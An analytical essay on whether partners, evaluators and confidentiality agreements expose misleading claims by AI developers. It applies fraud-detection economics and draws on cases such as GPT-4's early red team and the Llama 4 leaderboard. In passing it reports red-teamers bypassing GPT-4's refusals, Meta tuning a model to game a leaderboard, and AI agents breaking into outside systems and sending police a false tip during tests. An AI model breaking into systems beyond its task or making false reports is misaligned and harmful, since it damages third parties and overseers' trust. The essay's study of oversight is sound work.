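Both studies cover only frauds that somebody found. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), the same economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, to estimate how many frauds remain hidden.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen and had to find another auditor. The new auditors had every reason to examine the books they inherited closely, as did journalists and short sellers looking for similar frauds. The economists looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have known this scrutiny was coming.

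Suppose that a fraction f of companies commit fraud, whichever auditor they use. Let d be the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times, and s the chance that it comes to light under the extra scrutiny. Detected fraud then affects a fraction f × d of ordinary companies and f × s of former Andersen clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

(f × d) / (f × s) = d / s

The share of frauds that come to light in normal times (d) cannot exceed this ratio, because the probability that the extra scrutiny catches a fraud (s) cannot exceed 1. The economists' best estimate of the ratio was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck described the same result as investigators finding three times as much fraud at the former Andersen companies. If the extra scrutiny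 caught every fraud, a third of frauds come to light in normal times. If it caught only 80%, about 26% do.

The method fails if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies. The economists cite earlier studies that found no such difference. They also point out that Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and that the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. A harder problem is that nervous new auditors may have challenged accounts they would have passed in a calmer year, which would make normal detection look worse than it is. This effect should be largest for frauds that auditors detected and for corrected accounts, which are the basis of the best estimate. For securities fraud in general, the ratio was 0.47, so "between a third and a half" is probably a fairer summary than "a third".

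Even so, these companies had auditors, regulators, analysts and short sellers watching them, and at least half of the frauds went undetected. The reader in the running example, who starts with a 20% suspicion, would lower it only to between 12% and 14% if nothing were exposed.

Clients and competitors exposed only 7 of the 216 known frauds, or about 3%. If a third to a half of all frauds come to light, the chance that at least one of a company's clients or competitors exposes a given fraud is between 1% and 2%. Their silence would therefore barely lower a 20% estimate of the chance of fraud. Checks by customers should work much better for claims they can test themselves, as they did for Epic's.

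### When a partner speaks

The table compares the partners in the three cases. The last column shows time counted from when each partner had grounds for doubt, except for Michigan Medicine, where the count starts at the end of its data.

| Partner | What it could see | What it stood to lose by speaking | Whom it told | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | Theranos's own study and Holmes's answers | Little | Its own managers | 7 years |
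| Walgreens | A crude prototype, but no laboratory or live test | A deal that a rival might take | Nobody outside; its consultant told Walgreens | 5 years |
| Bosch | The software itself | A major customer and its own legal defence | Volkswagen | 8 years |
| Michigan Medicine | Every score and outcome in its own records | Some goodwill at Epic | A medical journal | 20 months |

Bosch probably knew the most and did not speak out, so knowledge alone was not enough to make partners speak. Fear does not fully explain their silence either, since Pfizer was far larger than the startup it was dealing with and had almost nothing to fear from it. Weber's job was to advise Pfizer, and once he had done so, nobody there had a reason to warn a drugstore chain. A company that tries an AI model, finds it disappointing and quietly stops using it would be behaving just like Pfizer. This kind of silence can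 happen without a threat or a contract, and it is probably the most common.

Unlike the others, Michigan Medicine employed people whose job was to measure things and publish the results. Some AI partners have such people too. Cloudflare, Mozilla and Tenable all published detailed accounts of Mythos Preview, and Tenable's was partly critical. Security companies gain customers by demonstrating their expertise, much as academics gain reputation from papers. Banks and water utilities benefit less from such publicity, and most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June look more like them than like Cloudflare.

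### What carries over to AI

A Glasswing partner can test the model on its own code, whereas Walgreens never got its live test. Epic is therefore a better comparison than Theranos for claims about performance. AI partners can also work faster, because they know within days whether a reported flaw is real, rather than waiting for a year of patient records.

They also need to work quickly. Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview in the programme by August 2026. A careful academic validation published twenty months after the model's launch would appear in December 2027 and describe a product that nobody was still using.

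A bank in the programme might fear that a rival bank would take its place if it made trouble, which is almost the same fear that drove Walgreens. Hospitals, by contrast, did not have to compete for Epic's sepsis tool.

Volkswagen's case is less encouraging for restricted releases. The engineers from West Virginia succeeded because Volkswagen sold its cars to the public, so they could drive one without anyone's permission. Outsiders can't do the equivalent while a model is available only to approved partners, who have a relationship with the developer to protect and therefore more reason to stay quiet. Outsiders can check the model once it is generally released, as they could with Fable 5.

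If anything, the Bosch comparison overstates how well partner access would expose concealment. Bosch had written the software and could see what it did, but most AI partners would never learn enough to have to decide, as Bosch did, whether to speak up.

The motives for exposing false claims also differ. Theranos misled patients about their health and Volkswagen broke pollution laws, so insiders had a moral reason to speak up and regulators were obliged to listen to them. An inflated benchmark score harms fewer people and may not be illegal.

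Financial rewards may matter more from now on. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, investors have been able to profit by betting against the company and then showing that it had misled them. Short sellers, who make such bets, exposed about as many of the 152 frauds as journalists did. They need evidence, and an engineer at a partner company may be willing to talk to them even if the partner itself would never publish anything.

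## How damaging facts about AI developers came out

Developers shared models confidentially with outside companies long before Project Glasswing, so the AI industry has its own record of what partners reveal. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, is one of the best-documented early cases.

### What leaked about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, but some outside businesses had been using it since August 2022. Casetext, a legal software company, got access before ChatGPT launched that November and decided within two weeks to rebuild its business around GPT-4, according to The Slow Hunch's *Jake Heller (Co-founder & CEO of Casetext)*. Khan Academy, an online school, began evaluating GPT-4 in 2022, and by the release more than 200 employees of the bank Morgan Stanley were using a system built on OpenAI's models every day, Analytics India Magazine reported. OpenAI had also hired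 50 academics and other experts to look for dangerous behaviour, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023).

Some news about GPT-4 got out before OpenAI announced it in March 2023. On 1 February, Albergotti (2023), in *ChatGPT is about to get even better*, cited people familiar with the product who said that GPT-4 was faster than ChatGPT and gave more detailed answers, and that Microsoft would soon add it to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing about a week later, but confirmed only after OpenAI's announcement that the preview ran on GPT-4, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023).

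Partners could withhold a model's name even while advertising that they used it. On 1 March 2023, the law firm Fisher Phillips announced that it was using Casetext's new assistant, which ran on "the most advanced large language model OpenAI ever created". The firm did not identify the model as GPT-4 until OpenAI did so two weeks later, as Fisher Phillips' *Breaking News* (2023) shows.

Everything in the February report was good publicity for OpenAI. The public did not learn how readily early versions gave harmful answers, or how large the model was. Rumour put it at 100 trillion parameters (weights). OpenAI withheld the figure even at the release, as Fortune (2023) noted. Ten days after the release, the news site Semafor reported one trillion, a hundredth of the rumoured figure, according to a reference page called *GPT 4*.

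Testers spoke more freely once GPT-4 was public. In April, Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, told the Financial Times that the model had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon.

This silence fits the leak rates estimated earlier but does little to narrow them down. Suppose that 50 testers and ten firms each had GPT-4 for six months on average, for 30 years of access in total. At the working rate of 1% a year, the chance that at least one of them would publish something damaging was only about 26%. Since none of them seems to have done so, the 3/n rule for clean records gives an upper limit of about 10% a year, well above the estimated range of 0.1% to 4%.

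### Nathan Labenz and the OpenAI board

One early user, Nathan Labenz, tried to raise an alarm. He co-founded Waymark, a startup that makes video advertisements with AI, and OpenAI gave the company early access because it had provided useful feedback before. He described what followed in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and more fully in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Both date from November 2023 and give only his side.

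Labenz was so impressed by the model that he asked to join any safety review. OpenAI added him to its red team, a group of outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. He worked unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week. By his account, the group had about 30 members, half of them were active, and most had little skill with language models. The Financial Times put the number at 50, which may include people he never met.

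The first version Labenz tested would help with any request, however harmful. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that was supposed to refuse such requests, but he got around its refusals within minutes. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the problem, so he sent them screenshots.

Labenz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release because it was not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but he worried about its successors. He asked OpenAI staff whether the company had set conditions for releasing the model and whether it had a plan for controlling stronger ones. They said they had a plan but could not describe it. He then told them he felt obliged to raise the matter with someone more senior, and they neither agreed nor told him not to.

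Friends in AI safety research advised Labenz to approach OpenAI's board, which could dismiss the chief executive. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. He urged her to try the model and to ask whether the company's controls were keeping up with its progress. She promised to look into it.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company. Another tester he had consulted had reported him. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

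Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model than the one he had tested and much better safeguards. He wrote to congratulate the team, and also told them that keeping testers uninformed might radicalise some of them. The team replied that they would do some things differently. By 2023 he was praising OpenAI for its investment in safety and for promising independent audits.

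Labenz told the public about the board member only after the board had dismissed Sam Altman, about a year after the events. He had worried that telling the story earlier would look like an attack on OpenAI. He also had not disclosed that GPT-4 would still help with a type of online fraud he had reported as a tester. He complained privately after each update, and OpenAI thanked him each time, but only the version released in November 2023 refused the most blatant form of the request. He admitted that he had stayed silent partly to protect his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

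Labenz was close to the ideal partner that defenders of informal verification have in mind. He understood the model, cared about safety, and was willing to annoy the developer. Even so, by early 2023 he had told outsiders nothing about the failed safeguards. He also had good reason to wait, because his evidence was already going out of date. If he had gone to a newspaper in October 2022, readers would have learned about an unfinished version whose worst faults OpenAI was working to fix.

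### Microsoft's test in India

Some people outside OpenAI used an early version of GPT-4 without knowing it. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Hardly anyone noticed the complaint until February 2023, when a journalist's disturbing conversation with the new Bing became famous. Fortune (2023) found the complaint still online and could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine, but they resembled what other users were seeing.

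Semafor reported that Microsoft did not initially tell the public about the Indian test. Microsoft had not told OpenAI's board either. The two companies had a joint committee to approve releases, but Microsoft ran the test without its approval. Altman knew but did not tell the board, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

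Microsoft told the New York Times that the Indian chatbot had not used GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news site, Microsoft did not admit that the chatbot had used GPT-4 until after a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) dates that investigation to April 2026, more than three years after the test.

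In this case the partner, Microsoft, was itself hiding something. It had closer access to GPT-4 than any other outside company, but it was using the model in its own product and had a reputation to protect. The only early public evidence came from an ordinary user, and it was of little use because nobody knew which model he had been talking to.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Independent evaluators can also keep a developer's secrets. In November 2024, Epoch AI, the research group that later reviewed the evidence on Mythos, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%.

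OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, its role came to light on the day it announced o3, when Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Nobody said then that OpenAI could also see most of the problems. In January 2025, a post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding. It included second-hand reports that OpenAI had the questions and answers, and a complaint that many contributors had never been told about the company's involvement.

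Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI was withholding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI had told only some of them. In a reply to the LessWrong post, an Epoch AI staff member called this a mistake and said the group should have pushed harder for the right to be open.

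OpenAI's score may still have been correct despite the arrangement. The company had promised, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the result, but said his group could not vouch for it until they had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen. That set of problems was still unfinished. The announcement would have impressed fewer people if they had known that OpenAI already had the answers to most of the test.

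Most of the mathematicians did not know about this, and Epoch AI had agreed by contract not to disclose it. Epoch AI now publishes a list of its funders with dates and amounts.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard

Outsiders caught Meta much faster. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. It also entered a version in LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. That version came second, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But users soon noticed that the version they had downloaded lacked the leaderboard version's chatty, emoji-filled style.

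Meta had entered a special version of Maverick, tuned to please voters, in LMArena's rankings. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the voters' comparisons so that others could judge them, and said in a statement on 8 April that Meta should have made the tuning clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

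In Meta's defence, its entry had "Experimental" in its name, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He was leaving to start his own company, so he had less reason to protect Meta.

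The users could compare the two versions without permission or inside knowledge because they had access to both. If Meta had released Llama 4 only to selected partners, fewer people could have made the comparison, and all of them would have had a relationship with Meta to protect. LeCun's remarks nine months later mainly settled whether the mismatch was deliberate.

### Who revealed what in 2026

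The year's disclosures came from many kinds of people, and outsiders found the first signs of Mythos. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how two researchers found a draft announcement in March that revealed the model's existence and Anthropic's fears about it. According to Mowshowitz, a commentator who posts as Tenobrus correctly concluded on 2 April that Anthropic was checking open-source projects for flaws without revealing that it had a more capable model. Tenobrus thought this explained the "undercover mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic announced the model and its work on open-source software five days later.

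The New Yorker investigation that led to Microsoft's admission also revealed older memos in which senior OpenAI staff had accused Altman of deception. Other evidence came from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. The case exposed an October 2022 email in which Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a free model, partly to discourage others from building similar ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

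Developers reported some of their own accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done the same, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026). In October, Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had had the tip since July but had marked it as spam, not knowing that it came from an AI model. Fortune (October 2026) reported that the police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable".

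Evaluators revealed other damaging facts. METR investigated a July test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, October 2026). In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

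Two employees criticised their companies as they left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI insiders had also issued a public warning in 2024, and earlier leavers had faced exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

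Amazon was the only partner company to bring a problem to light, through its June complaint to US officials about Fable 5's safeguards.

The table lists these disclosures in roughly chronological order. Where a disclosure had more than one source, it shows whoever appears to have supplied the important details first. The delay runs from the event or misleading statement until the public learned of it. A dash means the delay is unclear or the person was giving a general judgement.

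| What came out in 2026 | Who brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Meta used different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks | Departing employee | 9 months |
| Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model | Outside researchers, after Anthropic's mistake | 1 month |
| Anthropic was using that model on open-source projects | Outside commentator | Weeks |
| OpenAI staff had accused Altman of deception | Journalists | Over 2 years |
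| Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India | Journalists | Over 3 years |
| Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed | Partner, through officials and the press | Days |
| Altman wanted a free model to discourage rivals | Lawsuit by a rival | Over 3 years |
| About 700 OpenAI agents joined the Hugging Face break-in | Evaluator | About 1 month |
| Claude broke into outside systems in four tests | Developer | — |
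| Meta's and Google's models also broke into outside systems | Developers | — |
| Mythos 5 attacked a real software project | Government evaluator | Up to 3 months |
| Jacob Coxon called Anthropic and OpenAI irresponsible | Departing employee | — |
| Claude sent police a false tip | Developer | Over 2 months |
| David Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken | Departing employee | — |
| Anthropic's risk report understated acceleration | Evaluator | 2 to 3 months |

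The delays depended heavily on where the evidence was. When a model or its effects were in public view, outsiders needed days or weeks. Journalists and lawyers took years to reveal memos, emails and an undisclosed test. Evaluators also dealt with events inside companies or closed tests, but reported within about three months.

None of the disclosures in the table is attributed to a victim. If a model enters a company's systems, the company may notice the intrusion before anyone publishes it but, like the Philadelphia police, may not realise that an AI model was responsible.

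### How often a partner was the source

A partner company was the source of one of the fifteen disclosures, or about 7%. The share is one in thirteen without the two general judgements by departing employees, and one in eighteen if Anthropic's four intrusions are counted separately. These shares are close to the 5% of corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues found were revealed by clients or competitors, but with a single case the resemblance may be luck. Even if the fifteen were a random sample of all disclosures about AI developers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 0.2% to 32%.

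The cases in the table are prominent ones that became public in one unusually eventful year, not a random sample, and nobody can count the facts that stayed hidden. Some partners' employees may also have spoken to reporters in confidence, in which case the table lists the journalists as the source. The table also leaves out ordinary product criticism that partners published, such as Tenable's finding that Mythos Preview gave inconsistent results.

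The 7% is also weak evidence about whether partners reveal the damaging facts they know, because they could not have known most of these facts. They could not see Anthropic's internal report, OpenAI's memos or the developers' security tests. They could plausibly have known four of the fifteen: the existence of Mythos, its use on open-source projects, the test in India and the weakness in Fable 5. Anthropic's early customers kept the first two to themselves, which was ordinary discretion about an unannounced product. Microsoft denied the third. Only in the fourth case had a partner found a safety problem in another company's product, and that partner, Amazon, reported it within two days of the model's release.

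Amazon took a safety problem to the US government, and Labenz took one to OpenAI's board. Both went to people with power over the developer, and neither announced the problem publicly at the time. Amazon's complaint led to two models being taken offline within days, while Labenz lost his place on the red team because of his. Someone who judged developers by whether their partners contradicted them in public would have missed both complaints.

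## Whether confidentiality agreements keep partners silent

A confidentiality agreement may forbid a partner to correct a false claim it discovers. For about the first five weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's agreements kept partners' findings inside the programme. During those weeks, Mowshowitz and spor argued that the partners would have exposed Anthropic if it was lying.

### What Glasswing partners could not share

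By the time the restriction drew wide attention on 18 May, Anthropic was already loosening it. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic had begun telling partners the week before that they could generally disclose their involvement in Glasswing. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code from the programme with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which, according to Quartz, means allowing time for a patch and leaving out details that attackers could use.

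If Anthropic had to tell partners they could disclose their involvement, some had probably not felt free to do so. This may help explain why outsiders did not know who most of the 40 or so unnamed organisations were.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote in a letter to Dario Amodei that Anthropic had required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that the agreement stopped them from telling other organisations about critical vulnerabilities they had found (reproduced in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He gave the example of a large hospital that could not warn smaller ones running similar software.

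Anthropic gave Reuters a different account. A spokesperson said that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that Anthropic had added confidentiality protections to its agreements with partners because they asked for them. Partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings, and some feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known.

Both accounts can be true, since a company can require all its partners to sign terms that some of them requested. A bank has good reason to keep holes in its own systems secret, and because Glasswing partners share findings with each other, each also needed the others to keep those holes secret. But this justifies confidentiality agreements only for other partners' flaws. A bank can keep its own weaknesses secret without a contract, and a promise not to report, for example, that half of the model's warnings were false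 does not protect the bank.

The confidentiality terms bound all the partners, whoever asked for them. Because the terms gave every partner the same reason to stay silent, even 50 silent partners are weak evidence for the developer's claims.

Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but the dates make that doubtful. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, he released the letter the day the change became public, and Anthropic had told partners about the change in the days before. He may have raised the matter privately first.

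The old terms do not seem to have stopped all sharing. Quartz reported that banks with access to Mythos had been passing findings to community and regional banks outside the programme, while American Banker said the change let JPMorganChase do so "formally" for the first time. If some banks were sharing informally before the change, the restriction was loose in practice, at least for information that helped other defenders and did not embarrass anyone.

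Partners could also praise the model. Anthropic published their endorsements on launch day, and Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks publicly credited Mythos before 18 May. American Banker noted that Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in a single advisory on 13 May, compared with its usual fewer than five a month. By then Anthropic had probably begun telling partners about the new terms.

A confidentiality agreement can mislead outsiders more when the developer permits only praise than when it permits no comment at all. Suppose 30 of 50 partners like a model and 20 do not, and the developer lets only the satisfied ones speak. Outsiders then hear up to 30 endorsements and no complaints, as they might if the model were excellent. None of these reports describes Anthropic refusing permission to an unhappy partner, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

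### Whether the new terms allow criticism of the model

Anthropic described the new terms as a way to spread warnings about software flaws. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company supported partners in sharing findings "to triage vulnerabilities". Nobody quoted in the coverage mentioned criticism of Mythos itself. A partner's lawyer could read "findings" to include a high false-alarm rate, or to mean only the flaws that the model found.

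Gottheimer urged Anthropic to nullify only "that part of its NDA" which blocked warnings about cyber risks. He made the same request about Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted security researchers its most capable models for defensive work. His letter covers vulnerabilities, ways to exploit them and risks of misuse, so it offers little support to a partner that wants to report that a model is worse than its developer claimed.

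Some partners, such as Tenable and Cloudflare, have criticised the model. Both wrote about tests they ran on their own systems, and neither disputed Anthropic's main claims. Their posts are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates moderate criticism, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a partner that called the launch misleading.

The new terms also cover only what partners produced in the programme. If Anthropic told a partner in confidence about an unreleased model or an internal incident, the announced change would not free the partner to repeat it, even though that partner would be one of the few outsiders able to expose concealment.

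### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators also sign confidentiality terms, and in the autumn of 2026 they were arguing with developers about how strict these should be. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in private, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

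The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, and another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The bar seems reasonable for individuals, but it would stretch a small organisation like METR, which would need separate staff for each company. Observers could do more harm to the evaluation, since employees may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening.

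Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications. This was their position until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it can review and approve reports by new firms until they are familiar with its models. According to OpenAI, the company does not seek a veto over entire reports but usually takes out secret details, and evaluators can disclose any large cuts.

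Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic did not promise that METR could publish all the supporting material, and in November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Evaluators had already set out their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September with more than 100 signatories. Its signatories ask developers to give evaluators full editorial control and to let them disclose how much access they had and on what terms. They also ask that no payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators be free to publish disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported further demands in the letter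 for access to the company's board and protection from retaliation. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The letter also rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company they assess, which would seem to exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic. METR belongs to the forum, so it had an interest in rules that favour independent nonprofits like itself, but the conflict of interest it wanted to prevent is real.

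OpenAI could remove non-public information from an August report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the nonprofits' researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified.

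That last statement makes the report much more useful because readers know roughly where the gaps are. The changes to tone and emphasis are harder to judge. They may have corrected unfair wording or softened fair criticism, and a note about missing facts does not show which.

### Blocking a report and quietly editing it

A developer that can block an evaluator's whole report may do less damage than one that can delete passages from it. In the earlier example, an evaluator had a 70% chance of finding and disclosing a serious hidden problem, and a clean report lowered the estimated chance of such a problem from 20% to about 7%.

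Now suppose that the developer can secretly remove a bad finding, and succeeds in doing so with probability h. A report can then look clean because the evaluator missed the problem, which happens 30% of the time, or because the developer removed it:

P(clean report | problem) = 0.3 + 0.7h

Assume the report is always clean when there is no problem. With h = 0.5, the probability of a clean report despite a problem is 0.65. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.65 gives odds of about 0.16, or a 14% chance of a hidden problem. With h = 1, every report looks clean, so the reader's estimate stays at 20%.

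If the developer can only block the report as a whole, it has no reason to block a clean one, so a published clean report still lowers the estimate to 7%. If the developer blocks a bad report, readers will notice that nothing appeared and become suspicious, but only if somebody announced the review in advance.

Marked deletions fall between these cases, and how they are marked matters. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can say when it has made "large" deletions, but a short deletion can matter just as much. For example, the doubt that Anthropic left out of its public risk report in August would have fit in one sentence.

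### Whether terms work when nobody enforces them

A developer rarely needs to sue for a confidentiality agreement to have an effect. Suppose a partner thinks it has only a 1% chance of losing access worth $10 million if it publishes a critical test. Its expected loss is $100,000, and most companies have little to gain from publishing. The company's legal department usually reviews the decision too, and its staff get the blame if the company breaches a contract but little credit if it corrects the record.

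OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known example in the AI industry. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, in an agreement they were also forbidden to mention. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

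Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision embarrassing and said he had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents that contained the relevant powers and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

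If Altman was right, OpenAI had never carried out the threat. Former employees still knew that it could, and the public learned about the agreement only when one of the few people who had refused to sign spoke about it. The secrecy clause also kept outsiders from knowing why former employees were silent, so they could not take the agreement into account when interpreting that silence.

Less than two weeks later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns except with the companies that might be failing to address them. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) describes their demands:

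- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Companies should support open criticism by current and former staff.
- Where no adequate process exists, companies should not retaliate against people who take risk-related confidential information to the public.

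The signatories accepted that employees should use an internal process first if a good one exists. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, and that it needed to keep its technology from hostile countries.

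Employees can also fall silent without a new contract term. In autumn 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside organisations as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only their side, but their point about fear does not depend on whether OpenAI had a good reason to fire them. If employees cannot tell which conversations with outsiders could get them fired, they will avoid more conversations than the company intended.

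The economists Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found a similar effect with noncompete agreements, which forbid employees from joining a competitor. American workers who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states where courts would not enforce it. Many did not know that the agreement was void, and their employers had little reason to tell them.

A study of confidentiality agreements by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Starr is closer to the question here. California, Illinois and New Jersey had passed laws that stopped employers from using such agreements to hide unlawful conduct like harassment. The economists compared employees' reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, before and after the laws took effect, using reviews from other states to account for changes happening everywhere. Reviews in the three states became more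 negative relative to the others.

Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so confidentiality agreements apparently kept some people quiet even when their employers would have struggled to identify them. A partner company that publishes a test of an AI model doesn't have that protection, because the test is worth much less without the company's name on it. The study is still only indirect evidence about partners, because a company that finds a model disappointing usually lacks the personal grievance of an employee who has been harassed.

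### Penalties for blocking reports to regulators

US securities regulators have punished companies for the wording of confidentiality agreements, whether or not anyone enforced them. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 has forbidden impeding an individual from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

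| Year | Company | Penalty | What the agreement did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | KBR, an engineering company | $130,000 | Warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without approval |
| 2023 | Monolith Resources, a private energy company | $225,000 | Made departing staff give up whistleblower awards |
| 2023 | D. E. Shaw, an investment firm | $10 million | Barred staff from disclosing confidential information, with no exception for the commission |
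| 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities, a broker | $18 million | Stopped clients who had received settlements from contacting the commission |

In KBR, the first case under the rule, the commission acted because the warning's wording could discourage people, though it knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped. The J.P. Morgan case is more relevant to partner access because the agreements bound clients. The broker had asked hundreds of them to sign confidential releases that let them answer the commission's questions but not contact it on their own initiative.

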